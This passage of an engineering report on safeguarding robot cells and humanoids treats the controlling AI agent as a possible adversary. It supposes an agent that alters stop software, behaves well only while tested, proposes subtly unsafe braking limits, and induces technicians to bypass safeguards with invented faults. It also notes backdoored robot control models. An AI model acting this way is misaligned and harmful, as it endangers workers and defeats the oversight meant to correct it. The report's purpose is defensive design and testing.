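*Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, an August 2026 paper by four Siemens researchers, calls this problem the "fail-passive gap". Machine safety standards assume a machine without power is passive and therefore harmless. To find where that assumption fails, the researchers put a Unitree G1 humanoid in an otherwise conventional cell of 3 by 1.5 metres, where it carried small cubes between two stations on a conveyor. The conveyor closed off most of the sides, and a light curtain guarded the open one. The light curtain and an emergency stop button reported to a certified safety controller.

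In a Siemens reference design for ordinary machines, the safety controller then opens two contactors. The sensing part has a dangerous failure rate of 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, the logic 5.0 × 10⁻⁹ and the contactors 1.5 × 10⁻⁹. The total of about 7.4 × 10⁻⁹ meets PL e, the highest performance level.

The humanoid cell has no contactors. Its safety controller sends a stop message by radio to a software PLC, an ordinary program that does the job of a PLC, on the robot's own computer. This program then signals the walking software to bring the robot to a balanced standstill. Nobody has established a failure rate for the robot's part of the chain, so the researchers cannot calculate one for the whole chain, however reliable the light curtain and the safety controller are. They claim no PL or SIL for the complete system.

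They did work out how long each stage takes, partly from measurements and partly from data sheets and settings:

| Stage | Time |
|---|---|
| The light curtain detects a person | 11 ms |
| The signal enters the safety controller | 4–10 ms |
| The safety controller runs its program | 15–40 ms |
| The radio message reaches the robot | 30–39 ms, with a time limit of up to 192 ms |
| The robot's software PLC handles it | 5–20 ms |
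| The walking software brings the robot to a standstill | 300–1,000 ms |

The paper gives a worst case of about 1.1 seconds, which evidently assumes a radio delay of 39 milliseconds. If a message can take the full 192 milliseconds before the robot treats the link as lost, the total is nearly 1.3 seconds. The standard for placing light curtains assumes a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second, so the curtain would have to be about 2 metres from the robot, plus an allowance for the spacing of its beams. That distance is longer than the cell's shorter side.

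The robot may also be walking towards the person. The researchers limit this through its waypoints and commanded speed, but a hostile controller could ignore both.

The stopping time varies because a robot with one foot in the air has to finish its step before it can stand still. Braking too hard can tip the robot over, so a faster stop is not always safer.

In the main test, the researchers interrupted communication in four ways, three times each. The robot reached a stable standstill within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds in all twelve trials. That is encouraging, but a robot that fell in 22% of such trials would have about a 5% chance of passing all twelve. The researchers have not yet reported stopping distances or how reliably the robot stops when someone crosses the light curtain.

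The robot's stop has been tentatively compared to a category 1 stop, in which the motors lose power after braking. If the motors stay on to keep the robot balanced, however, the stop is closer to category 2, which the rules do not permit as an emergency stop. The cell's operators also reset the stop through a screen. With an agent on the network, a reset button wired to the safety controller would be safer.

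### What operating hours can prove

Experience might seem a way to supply the missing failure rate. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reports that humanoids from Agility Robotics, a US manufacturer, have logged more than 65,000 hours at customers' sites and elsewhere. Suppose that none of those hours included a dangerous failure of the stop. With no failures in n hours, statisticians can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/n, which here gives

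3 / 65,000 ≈ 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour

That is only enough for PL a, the lowest level. PL d would take about 3 million hours without a dangerous failure, and PL e about 30 million. A major update to the walking software could make the earlier hours irrelevant. Accident-free hours, however many, also wouldn't show how the stop behaves when an agent has altered it.

### When the agent controls the balance

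Software that has to keep running during a stop is part of the safety function, whether or not anyone has certified it. If an agent controls the humanoid's computer, the robot can keep walking even after the safety controller sends a correct stop message. In the Siemens cell, the software PLC that receives the message runs on the same ordinary Linux computer as the walking software, so an agent with full control of that computer could alter both. This arrangement gives engineers a standard interface to the robot, but it does not separate the safety function from the software it has to control.

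A circuit that cuts the robot's power would still work, because it doesn't depend on the software, but the robot would fall. If the robot is behind a barrier with nobody inside, this is an acceptable way to end an attack, because the owner loses at most the robot.

Without a barrier, the safety controller must either leave possibly hostile software in control for another second or drop a heavy machine beside a person. A timer could give the robot a fixed time to stop and sit down, then cut the power whether or not it has done so. But if the timer allowed 1.3 seconds, hostile software could walk the robot 1.3 metres towards someone at 1 metre per second, and the falling robot could reach another 1.7 metres. Everyone would therefore have to be at least 3 metres away when the timer started. Sitting down may also take longer than 1.3 seconds, and each extra second would add a metre to that distance.

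Blocking a network can also endanger people. Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes an earlier version of the company's humanoid robot, Digit, that had its safety controller outside the robot and fell if communication failed. An agent that blocks a fenced robot arm's safety messages only stops production, but doing the same to this version of Digit could have made it fall beside someone.

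Agility then put a safety controller inside Digit and added a controlled stop for when the robot loses communication. According to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*, the motors stay powered until the robot can stop without falling. This makes a lost connection much less dangerous, but the stop now depends on the software that balances the robot. An assessor should ask which computer runs that software and who can update it.

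Updates matter because a harmful change may be hard to detect. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety in AI-controlled machines, describes how poisoned training data or a compromised update could plant a hidden behaviour in a robot's control model, which a particular scene might trigger long afterwards. Comparing the installed model with a reference copy would not reveal the behaviour if the reference copy already contained it. The survey uses this example to illustrate how harm can spread through a system, so it doesn't show how often such attacks happen.

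### The unfinished standard for balancing robots

The draft standard ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, is meant to cover these machines. It applies to legged or wheeled robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. In June 2026 it was a committee draft under review, with further votes to come before publication. DIN, the German standards body, lists a project begun in January 2026 to adopt it as a European standard.

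The draft covers workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access. A second part will deal with integrating the robots into complete applications. Like the standard for robot arms, the draft covers only intended use and misuse that the manufacturer can reasonably foresee, so a buyer should not assume that it covers a hostile controller.

Research has also concentrated on accidents. In *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, Sárosi (2025) reviewed 121 studies published from 2021 to 2025 and found that most concerned physical safety, while fewer addressed cybersecurity or standards.

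### AI inside the safety function

Earlier versions of Agility Robotics' Digit robot worked behind barriers, which protect people without having to detect them. Agility designed the Digit 5, unveiled in September 2026, to work without barriers. Claims Journal reports that it uses AI and new sensors to detect nearby people, and stops or sits if necessary to avoid a collision. The detection runs on an NVIDIA computer inside the robot. If the AI fails to detect someone, the robot may not stop for that person, even when all its hardware is working.

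ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024) distinguishes AI used inside a safety function from AI that controls a machine protected by a conventional safety function. The example cell belongs to the second group because its gate switch works the same way no matter who wrote the robot program. The report also covers the use of AI to help engineers design safety functions.

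TR 5469 sorts AI technology into three classes by how well engineers can verify it. Engineers can develop and check class I technology with existing functional safety standards. Class II needs additional methods to fill the gaps in those standards. Nobody has identified sufficient methods for class III. A simple model of a well-understood physical process might be class I. A neural network that recognises people is at best class II, because nobody can write a complete specification of what a person looks like from every angle. ISO/IEC lists the lack of such a specification among the obstacles to verification, along with limited test coverage, unpredictable behaviour and gradual drift.

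The draft software requirements for the third edition of IEC 61508 refer to these classes. The draft applies to class I, but its wording is unclear on how it treats classes II and III. It cites ISO/IEC TR 5469 and the newer ISO/IEC TS 22440 series for details. That series includes general considerations on how security threats can affect an AI system's safety. The part with worked examples was still a committee draft in April 2026, when the comment period closed.

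Like a SIL, a class does not show whether an agent can replace the AI, and an attacker may not need access to the computer. Feng and colleagues describe laser attacks that make a robot's distance sensor register objects that do not exist or miss real ones. Patterns and projected light can also mislead cameras. In most of these attacks, people use equipment near the robot, but an agent that controls an arm could block a camera's view with it. Blocking a light curtain, by contrast, stops the machine, because the curtain only has to register that something has interrupted a beam.

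### A language model that derives the limits

Another approach is to use a language model while designing the safety function and leave it out when the robot runs. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics*, built a prototype of this kind for a robot working near people. The language model interprets ISO 13849 and helps produce values for a safety rule, which engineers then have to verify. Ordinary code applies the rule. It compares the distance between person and robot with

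maximum relative speed × signal delay + 1.5 × braking distance

and triggers a stop if the person is too close. The same values always produce the same decision, and the language model cannot change its mind while the robot is moving.

But the code still depends on a second AI model, a neural network that finds people in the camera images. The code calculates the distance from the network's results, so if the network misses a worker, the code has no distance to compare and lets the robot continue. Huang and colleagues measured the system's response time over 10,000 cycles and found a longest delay of 58 milliseconds, but they do not report how often the network missed a person.

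The prototype runs on two identical boards, each of which can stop the robot. This protects against a broken board, but if both boards use the same neural network, they may miss the same person. The prototype detected a frozen AI processor in 2 milliseconds but took 2 seconds to detect a sensor fault, because its designers wanted to avoid false alarms. In those 2 seconds, a person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 3.2 metres with only the other board's sensor to protect them.

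The rule itself also needs checking. Suppose that an arm moving at 2 metres per second needs 0.4 seconds and 0.4 metres to brake, and that a person walks towards it at 1.6 metres per second. The relative speed is 3.6 metres per second, so with the longest measured delay the rule requires

3.6 × 0.058 + 1.5 × 0.4 ≈ 0.81 metres

During the delay, the gap shrinks by 0.21 metres. While the arm brakes over its 0.4 metres, the person walks another 0.64 metres, so the distance needed is 1.25 metres. The published rule leaves out most of the person's movement during braking. At a separation of 0.81 metres, the person would meet the arm while it was still moving at about 1 metre per second. An engineer can easily correct the rule, but the code will enforce the wrong distance until someone does.

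So although the language model no longer runs when the final decision is made, the values it proposed still determine when the robot stops. A hostile model could propose a braking distance that looked plausible but was too short, and an engineer who checked only the form of the rule might approve it. The braking distance should be measured on the actual robot, and the agent that runs the robot should have no part in deriving its limits.

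Huang and colleagues also tested AI that looks for unfamiliar objects and dangerous behaviour. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, it averaged 0.68 for objects and 0.75 for behaviour, but scored 0.45 on one dataset. These functions ran on a separate workstation and are far from ready to protect people. The researchers describe the whole design as a path towards PL d and do not claim full certification.

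Feng and colleagues argue that checks on an AI model's decisions should supplement interlocks and limits on physical contact, because each deals with different hazards. This makes sense for the example cell, where AI could watch for a worker who looks unwell while the light curtain still stops the arm. This advice is harder to apply to a humanoid robot without barriers, which has less conventional protection to supplement.

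### Brakes, supports, distance and smaller robots

Designers can make the machine less dependent on software by giving it a way to lose power safely, or by keeping people away from it when it loses power.

| Remedy | What happens without power | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Spring-closed brakes in the legs | The joints lock, but the robot can still topple in mid-step | Extra weight in every braked joint |
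| An overhead rail and harness | The robot hangs from the rail | The robot can work only below the rail |
| A wide base on wheels | The robot stays upright, if brakes hold the upper body | No stairs, and less access to narrow spaces |
| Sitting down before the power goes off | The robot has little height left to fall | Time, and software that still works |
| A barrier around the robot | The robot falls where nobody can be | Floor space, and no close work with people |
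| A smaller, lighter robot | The robot falls with less energy | Less reach and a smaller load |

Having the machine sit down is the weakest of these remedies against a hostile controller, because the software has to carry it out. The others work whatever the software does, provided the rail, base or barrier is strong enough.

Barriers are expensive in a large warehouse. Daniel Diez, Agility's chief business officer, told Bloomberg that a customer could not put 150 robots behind individual plexiglass walls of 10 by 20, presumably feet. Those enclosures would take up about 2,800 square metres. Diez has an interest in saying this because he sells robots that work without barriers, but the barriers would still be expensive. A shared area for several robots would need fewer walls, although one person entering it might then stop all of them.

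Making a robot smaller has limits too. Halving both the height and the weight of the humanoid in the earlier example would cut the energy of its fall to about 146 joules, still three times that of the dropped casting. Manufacturers also want robots that carry more. The Digit 5 can lift about 23 kilograms, up from 16, and would probably drop that load when it fell.

Before choosing a remedy, an owner should ask whether the job needs legs. Claims Journal notes that legged humanoids are less predictable near people than similar wheeled robots and pose a bigger safety risk. The Siemens robot carried a one-inch cube between two stations on a conveyor. A fixed arm with ordinary brakes could probably do that, and its safety controller could cut the power without making the arm fall.

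## Building the protection, testing it and keeping it in place

The example cell can lose power without becoming dangerous, so parts that no program controls can provide much of its protection. The owner should choose those parts first, because each one limits the harm that a malicious change to the safety program can do.

### Hazards that only software prevents

Process plants have a method called Security PHA Review for finding hazards that depend entirely on software. PHA stands for process hazard analysis, the family of studies that includes HAZOP. The International Society of Automation (ISA, 2016) described the method.

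Marszal sets out the steps in *Managing the Cybersecurity Threat to Hazardous Process Plants*. A team takes an existing hazard study and asks of each scenario whether someone in control of the plant's computers could cause it and, if so, whether that person could also defeat every safeguard. Alarms, operators' responses to alarms and programmable safety controllers count as "hackable", but a relief valve does not, because the pressure opens it. One safeguard that the attacker cannot defeat is enough for the team to move on to the next scenario. Otherwise, the team must either add a safeguard that software cannot alter or make the control system meet an IEC 62443 security level that matches the severity of the harm.

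Marszal's example is a reactor in which hydrogen removes impurities from a chemical feed. The reaction gives off heat, so cold hydrogen flows in between the layers of catalyst. If a hostile controller shuts off the cold hydrogen, the temperature rises, the reaction speeds up, and the vessel and its pipes eventually melt open. The plant has two alarms that call for an operator and one automatic shutdown, but an attacker in control of the computers could defeat all three.

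If the resulting fire could kill one person, the rules in the example require security level 2, which the plant can manage. If a toxic cloud could kill several people outside the plant, they require level 4, which Marszal considers very difficult and expensive to reach. A relief valve cannot stop this reaction, and a stronger vessel would not help because the temperature has no upper limit. The team therefore adds a wired copy of the shutdown. A second temperature sensor produces a current that varies with the temperature, and when the current passes a set value, a simple relay cuts the power to the shut-off valve, which closes it.

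The review then sets no security requirement for this hazard, which is too lenient. The wired copy closes the same valve as the programmable shutdown, so a stuck valve disables both, and a hostile controller can wait until the valve sticks. Security level 2 is also hard to justify for a hazard that could kill someone, now that agents have made expert attacks easier to carry out. For any such hazard, the team should add a safeguard that contains no software, whatever security level the plant can reach.

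When the attacker is an agent, the review team should also ask where the person's instructions come from for every human action in the hazard study. In a podcast by his consultancy, Kenexis, Marszal gives the example of an operator who adds two bags of a reactant instead of three, and treats this as a cause that nobody can hack. But an agent that writes the work instructions can cause the same error just by changing the number.

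*Addressing the Security Requirements in Functional Safety Standard IEC 61511-1:2016* (Cusimano and Gale, 2018) recommends a different method, the cyber PHA. Engineers visit the site, look for weaknesses in the control system, and then rate the likelihood and severity of each attack in a workshop. *Security PHA Review for Consequence-Based Cybersecurity* (Marszal and McGlone, 2019) argues that existing methods overlook safeguards inherently safe against cyberattack and have trouble with the frequency of deliberate attacks. Cusimano and Gale agree that no database of such frequencies exists, so their ratings only compare attacks with one another.

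The two methods overlap more than this dispute suggests. A 2017 ISA technical report on the cyber PHA includes a step for finding scenarios in which the cause and all the barriers are hackable. For the example cell, Security PHA Review should come first because it does not depend on guesses about likelihood. The cyber PHA's site visit is then a good way to find out who can reach the safety program.

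### The review applied to the example cell

The fence passes the review immediately. The gate switch, light curtain, emergency stop and speed monitor do not, because they all act through a safety controller that engineers program from the plant network. The most useful addition is a safety relay with fixed logic. The gate switch, light curtain and emergency stop buttons would send signals to both the relay and the safety controller, and either device could cut the torque. An altered safety program could then no longer keep the arm moving when the gate was open.

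The hazards in the table come from the worst-command list. The safeguards are suggestions that a designer would have to check against the real robot.

| Hazard | Hostile command | Safeguard without software | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The arm hits a worker's hand at the table | Move to the table at full speed | Light curtain connected to the fixed relay | The arm needs time to stop, and the curtain may have settings of its own |
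| The arm hits someone who opens the gate | Keep moving | Gate switch connected to the fixed relay | A technician could bridge the switch |
| The arm hits a technician working inside | Exceed the manual speed limit | Three-position switch connected to the fixed relay | The speed limit still depends on the safety program |
| The arm breaks through the fence | Swing beyond the work area | Steel stop on the arm's base joint | The arm can still hit the fence within its work area |
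| A casting flies out of the cell | Open the gripper in mid-swing | Spring-closed gripper that gets air to open only when a cam on the base joint is at the table or the machine tool | The arm could release a casting at speed as it passes the table |
| The machine tool ejects a casting | Start the spindle too early | Pressure switch on the clamp, in the spindle's power circuit | The pressure does not show whether the casting sits straight |
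| Castings fall off a full table | Keep the conveyor running | Switch on the table that cuts the conveyor's power | Somebody could wedge the switch |
| The arm restarts with someone inside | Resume work after a reset | Main switch locked off with the technician's own padlock | People may not bother for short jobs |

The third gap is the most serious. If the arm accelerated from 0.25 metres per second at 5 metres per second squared, it would travel 0.75 metres in the half-second that a technician might need to let go of the switch. Technicians should therefore do as much of the work as possible with the power locked off. The owner could replace the open light curtain with a solid hatch to stop a casting thrown across the table, but this would slow down loading.

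### Who may change the safety program

The speed monitor still needs a program, so the owner has to control changes to that program. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from nine agencies in seven countries, warns that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", partly because they can invent plausible but false information.

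In the example cell, the agent should have no account on the safety controller or on the dedicated laptop that programs it. Before any change to the safety logic, one person should write down which hazard it concerns and what the machine should do differently. A second person should then compare the new logic with that description before anyone signs or installs it. Neither person should rely on the agent's summary of the change, which could leave out a critical line.

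CISA also recommends recording an AI system's actions under an identity separate from those of users and other machines. This would fill a gap in draft EN 50742, which does not require a record of who made a change. If the agent needs data from the machine, CISA prefers that the control network send the data out, so that the agent needs no standing connection into that network.

The plant's own documents may not show everyone who has access. Cusimano and Gale consider interviews and questionnaires inadequate for assessing a safety system, and want assessors to examine its physical and logical connections on site. They count authorised users and outside contractors with high-level access among the threats.

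COVR's *Maintain safe distance* (2021), a test procedure for robot arms that work near people, recommends saving a backup of the program that passed the tests and locking the controller against unauthorised changes. It requires new tests after any modification. It also warns that the safety settings are often part of the robot program or inseparable from it. If an agent adjusted such a robot's program every night, the owner would have to retest the cell every morning. A buyer should therefore ask whether a robot's safety settings stay the same when its program changes.

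### Tests with an uncooperative controller

Engineers normally test a machine with the program it will run in production. But if no safety function monitors the robot's speed, COVR's procedure requires testing at the robot's maximum speed, because the program alone cannot guarantee a lower one. In a hostile-controller test, the same reasoning applies to everything else the ordinary controller does.

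Engineers should write the test program with the manufacturer's help and keep the agent out of it, because the agent could behave well during the tests and misbehave afterwards. During the tests, nobody may be inside the fence or anywhere a casting could land, and the engineers need an independent way to cut the power. CISA advises owners to test AI systems on separate equipment before moving them into production, and notes that virtual controllers speed up testing when physical effects do not matter. These tests depend on physical conditions that a simulation cannot show, such as how worn a brake is.

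| Test | What the controller does | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Worst motion | Moves the stretched-out arm at full speed with the heaviest load | The arm stops within the distance that the designer assumed |
| No braking | Ignores the request to brake, then accelerates in a later run | The same distance is still enough |
| Lost communication | Keeps moving while an engineer disconnects each network cable in turn | The arm stops in time and stays stopped |
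| False signals | Reports that the arm is slow, stationary or clear when it is not | The safety functions still act correctly |
| Restart | Sends movement commands throughout the stop | Nothing moves before a person resets the cell from outside |

For each kind of motion, the engineers trigger the gate switch, the light curtain and the buttons separately. They do this at several points along the arm's path because, according to COVR, nobody can determine the worst point in advance. A sensor with a wire attached to the arm measures the distance travelled. It should send its readings to a separate computer, since a hostile robot controller could falsify them.

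COVR recommends ten repeats of the test, and its worked example shows why one is not enough. The sensor detects people 1.85 metres along the robot's line of travel. The three runs listed would require detection at 1.844, 1.898 and 1.886 metres, so the first passes by 6 millimetres and the other two fail.

The results determine where the light curtain has to be. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards* gives the formula from the 2024 edition:

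S = K × T + D<sub>DS</sub> + Z

S is the distance between the light curtain and the danger. K is the speed at which a person approaches, usually 1.6 metres per second when the distance is over half a metre. T is the time the whole system takes to stop the machine. When engineers measure T, they use the highest of ten results. The other two terms are allowances, such as one for how far a hand can reach before the curtain detects it.

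Suppose the curtain responds within 0.1 seconds and the arm then makes the timed category 1 stop from the emergency stop example. If the controller brakes as commanded, T is 0.5 seconds and K × T is 0.8 metres. If it accelerates the arm until the half-second timer runs out, T is 1.5 seconds and K × T is 2.4 metres. With a monitor that cuts the torque when the arm fails to brake, T is 0.6 seconds and K × T is 0.96 metres. Nobody can load castings by hand across a gap of 2.4 metres, so this cell would need the monitor.

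### What a pass leaves open

The PFD formula assumes regular checks for hidden faults, called proof tests. An engineer opens the gate, and the function passes if the arm stops. But the robot controller brakes on command during this test, so a stop that depends on the controller can pass every year. The hostile-controller test is meant to detect this dependence. Engineers should run it before the cell first goes into service and after any change to the drives, brakes, tools or safety settings.

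Proof tests are still necessary, because contacts stick and brakes wear. Universal Robots' *Testing Stopping Performance* tells owners to check periodically whether stopping has become slower. It exempts robots whose safety functions monitor stopping time or distance, because this checks their stopping continuously. An owner who cannot rule out tampering with those functions should measure stopping performance anyway.

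Ten passes in a row, like the humanoid's twelve trials, are too few to establish a performance level, so the reliability figures have to come from component data. The tests also cover only the commands the engineers thought of and the safety program installed that day.

If a robot passes under the worst conditions, engineers would have no strong reason to measure its stops again when the agent changes its program, because the robot should stop more easily when it moves more slowly with a lighter load. This works only if the agent cannot change the safety settings and if the tools and loads stay within the tested range. COVR's procedure would still require new tests, and an owner who wanted to skip them would have to justify this in the risk assessment.

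### How often people defeat safeguards

People can undo all of this protection in their daily work by defeating safeguards. DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, published in February 2024, reports a survey of 839 people, mostly safety professionals, from 2020 to 2022. On average, they estimated that safeguards were defeated on 27.2% of the machines they dealt with, including 17.2% where this was done only for certain tasks and 10% where it was permanent. In wood and metal companies, the estimated total was 39.6%.

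Of the respondents, 45.4% reported that people frequently or permanently defeated movable guards, such as the gate in the example cell. The share was 32.1% for fixed guards and 14.9% for protective devices such as light curtains. About a quarter of respondents knew of an accident that a defeated safeguard had caused at a company they worked for or supervised. EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022) attributes roughly 10,000 injuries a year in Germany to defeated safeguards.

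These figures are estimates, not inspection results, and DGUV recruited many of the respondents through trade fairs, journals and social media. The situation may also be improving, since 57.3% thought that people defeated fewer machines than ten years earlier. For *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006), researchers questioned about 1,000 experts and examined about 200 machines. DGUV cites that study as showing that people bypassed more than a third of safeguards on metalworking machines. That study counted safeguards, while the new survey counts machines, so comparing them does not give a reliable trend. *Testing and Improving an ISO 14119-Inspired Tool to Prevent Bypassing Safeguards* (Haghighi, Jocelyn and Chinniah, 2024) still describes bypassing as a common problem.

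Even if the true figure were much lower, it would outweigh the hardware failures in a SIL calculation. A 10% chance that someone has permanently defeated a safeguard is more than 100 times the speed monitor's PFD. At that rate, an agent that controlled 20 machines would have about an 88% chance of finding at least one with a defeated safeguard, assuming the machines are independent. It might even learn which one from maintenance records.

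A hostile agent can also give people a reason to bypass a safeguard. In the survey, 63.3% of respondents named troubleshooting and clearing faults as tasks for which people most often defeat safeguards. An agent could jam castings in the gripper several times a shift until a technician bridged the gate switch to watch the arm up close. While any safeguard is off, the agent should therefore be physically disconnected from the cell, and a person at the machine should control every movement.

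DGUV explains that people have a reason to defeat a safeguard when the machine offers no safe way to do a job. A slow manual mode that lets a technician see the gripper clearly may prevent more bypasses than another warning sign. Haghighi and colleagues developed a tool for assessing the incentive to bypass safeguards, and an owner could use it before buying a machine.

Where managers tolerated defeated safeguards, respondents estimated that 33% of machines had them, compared with 22.9% elsewhere, and were about twice as likely to report an accident. Awkward machines could explain part of these differences, because they cause accidents and also make managers more lenient.

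The most popular remedy, chosen by 72.4% of respondents, was "intelligent" safeguards, such as cameras that tell people from machinery and controls that detect when someone has defeated a guard. If a software agent operates in the cell, the assessor has to ask who can change these safeguards' software. A wired lamp that stays on while a bypass is active does less but is harder to falsify.

### Service visits and updates

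Outside technicians can also weaken the protection. In the survey, 21.3% of respondents had known a manufacturer's staff to defeat safeguards during installation or service. Some machines arrived with substitute actuators, which make a switch register the guard as closed when it is open. The owner should check the gate switch and the relay wiring on delivery and after each technician's visit.

A remote service connection should stay unplugged until someone at the plant is expecting a particular service job. Whoever plugs it in should clear people from the cell first and unplug it when the job is finished. The unplugging should be done by hand because an agent might extend a software timer.

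Updates need similar care because new drive software could change how the drive stops the motor. The plant can install an update in one cell, repeat the stopping tests there, and only then update the others. After these tests, the plant should make a new backup the reference copy and keep the old one in case the update turns out to be malicious.

### Messages that ask someone to turn a key

An agent that cannot get past a wired relay can still ask a technician to bridge it. It could support the request with an invented fault history, part number and delivery date for a replacement switch. If the technician checks with a colleague, that helps only if the agent cannot interfere with the answer.

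According to E&E News, a US outlet that covers energy, the security team at the plant attacked with TRITON changed passwords and began to require a second login step with codes sent to employees' phones. The attackers captured the codes by changing phone numbers in the company's contact lists. A changed number could also mislead a technician who looks up the safety engineer in the plant's directory. A printed list of numbers at the machine would avoid this.

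Requiring both a technician and a manager to approve a bypass offers little protection if both rely on the same screen. If it wrongly shows a switch as faulty, it can mislead them both, just as a single fault can disable two identical channels. The manager's approval may also be easy to get, since 50.7% of respondents in DGUV's survey knew of a case where a superior was aware of a defeated safeguard.

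CISA recommends training staff to check an AI system's output against other sensor readings, such as voltage, and against their own senses. It warns that heavy reliance on AI can erode the skills they need to do this. In the example cell, the technician can look at the arm through the fence and measure the voltage before believing that the robot is off.

In most of these cases, any message can be a reason to stop the machine, but a message alone is not enough reason to reset it, turn its mode key or bypass a safeguard. Someone has to go to the machine and find physical evidence first. Removing the mode key and securing it also gives people time to ask why they need it, because they have to fetch it. Automation World's *Cyber Attack Hits Safety System in Critical Infrastructure* reports that the manufacturer told customers to remove and secure the key after TRITON.

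### False trips, lost flexibility and slower updates

Every added device that can stop the cell can also stop it unnecessarily. The fixed relay would stop the arm whenever a worker reached through the light curtain, even if the arm was working at the machine tool. If a worker loaded a casting every four minutes and each stop delayed production by six seconds, the cell would lose 2.5% of its production time. A cam switch on the arm's base joint could bypass the curtain while the arm faced away from the table. This would recover most of the lost time, but it would add another part to test.

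False trips matter because they give people a reason to bypass the relay. They are far more expensive in a chemical plant, where restarting can take days. Designers there often use three sensors and require two to agree before a shutdown, which reduces false trips without adding software if relays do the voting.

Fixed parts also make the cell less adaptable. A new product might require the arm to reach past the steel stop, and a mechanic would then have to move the stop. Relays provide less detailed diagnostics than a programmable controller, so faults can stay hidden longer and proof tests matter more. The owner has to estimate how often the cell's work will change. A cell that handles the same casting for years loses little by using fixed parts, while a workshop with a new part every day might keep more of its limits in the safety controller and spend more on protecting that controller.

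Plant operators may be tempted to postpone security fixes because every update requires testing. Delay is dangerous for the safety controller and the drives because it leaves known flaws open. Operators can update the robot controller sooner if the stops do not depend on its software, which is another advantage of the relay.

### Restarting after an incident

The TRITON attackers kept their access because the plant restarted after the June 2017 shutdown before anyone had found them. E&E News reports that specialists from Schneider Electric ran tests on site, took the safety controller back to their laboratory and found nothing very unusual. The plant had asked them about an apparent malfunction, not an intruder. Dark Reading's *Triton/Trisis Attack Was More Widespread Than Publicly Known* also reports that Schneider Electric did not identify the June incident as a cyberattack.

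"No fault found" is therefore a poor reason to restart. But a full investigation after every unexplained stop would be expensive, and people would soon avoid reporting such stops. For the example cell, a reasonable compromise is to compare the safety program with the offline copy after the first unexplained stop, and to treat a second as an attack until engineers find another cause.

The person responsible for production targets should not decide whether to restart the cell. A safety engineer and a security specialist could each put a padlock on the switch that supplies power to the motors, so that neither can restart the cell alone. Neither the agent nor any report it has written should influence the decision.

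The controllers should stay on at first, even though the motors have no power. Switching them off would erase any evidence in working memory, where TRITON made its changes. Once specialists have copied what they need, the work can proceed in this order:

1. Disconnect the agent, the plant network and every remote connection. Change passwords from a clean computer, and confirm the phone numbers for login codes in person.
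2. Choose a backup from before the agent could have altered the project files. Yesterday's copy may already contain the change, so the copy saved after the last successful acceptance test is usually the best choice.
3. Reinstall the safety controller's firmware and program from the dedicated laptop, rather than relying on a comparison.
4. Do the same for the drives, then for the robot controller, the machine tool, the conveyor and the operator screens.
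5. Inspect the gate switch, the relay and their wiring for bypasses that someone may have fitted at the agent's request.
6. Restore power with nobody inside the fence and the network still disconnected, and repeat the hostile-controller tests.
7. Let people return, and run the cell for a time with the tested robot program and without the agent.

The empty cell in the sixth step guards against malicious code that the engineers have missed. At the TRITON plant, investigators considered the whole organisation compromised. They feared that hidden code would run once the attackers were disconnected.

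CISA likewise recommends keeping a record of a known good state, planning for attacks on AI systems and being able to return to conventional automation or manual control. The plant needs this fallback because it may take months to learn how the agent gained access. Until then, the agent should stay disconnected, and the cell can keep running on a program that engineers have tested.
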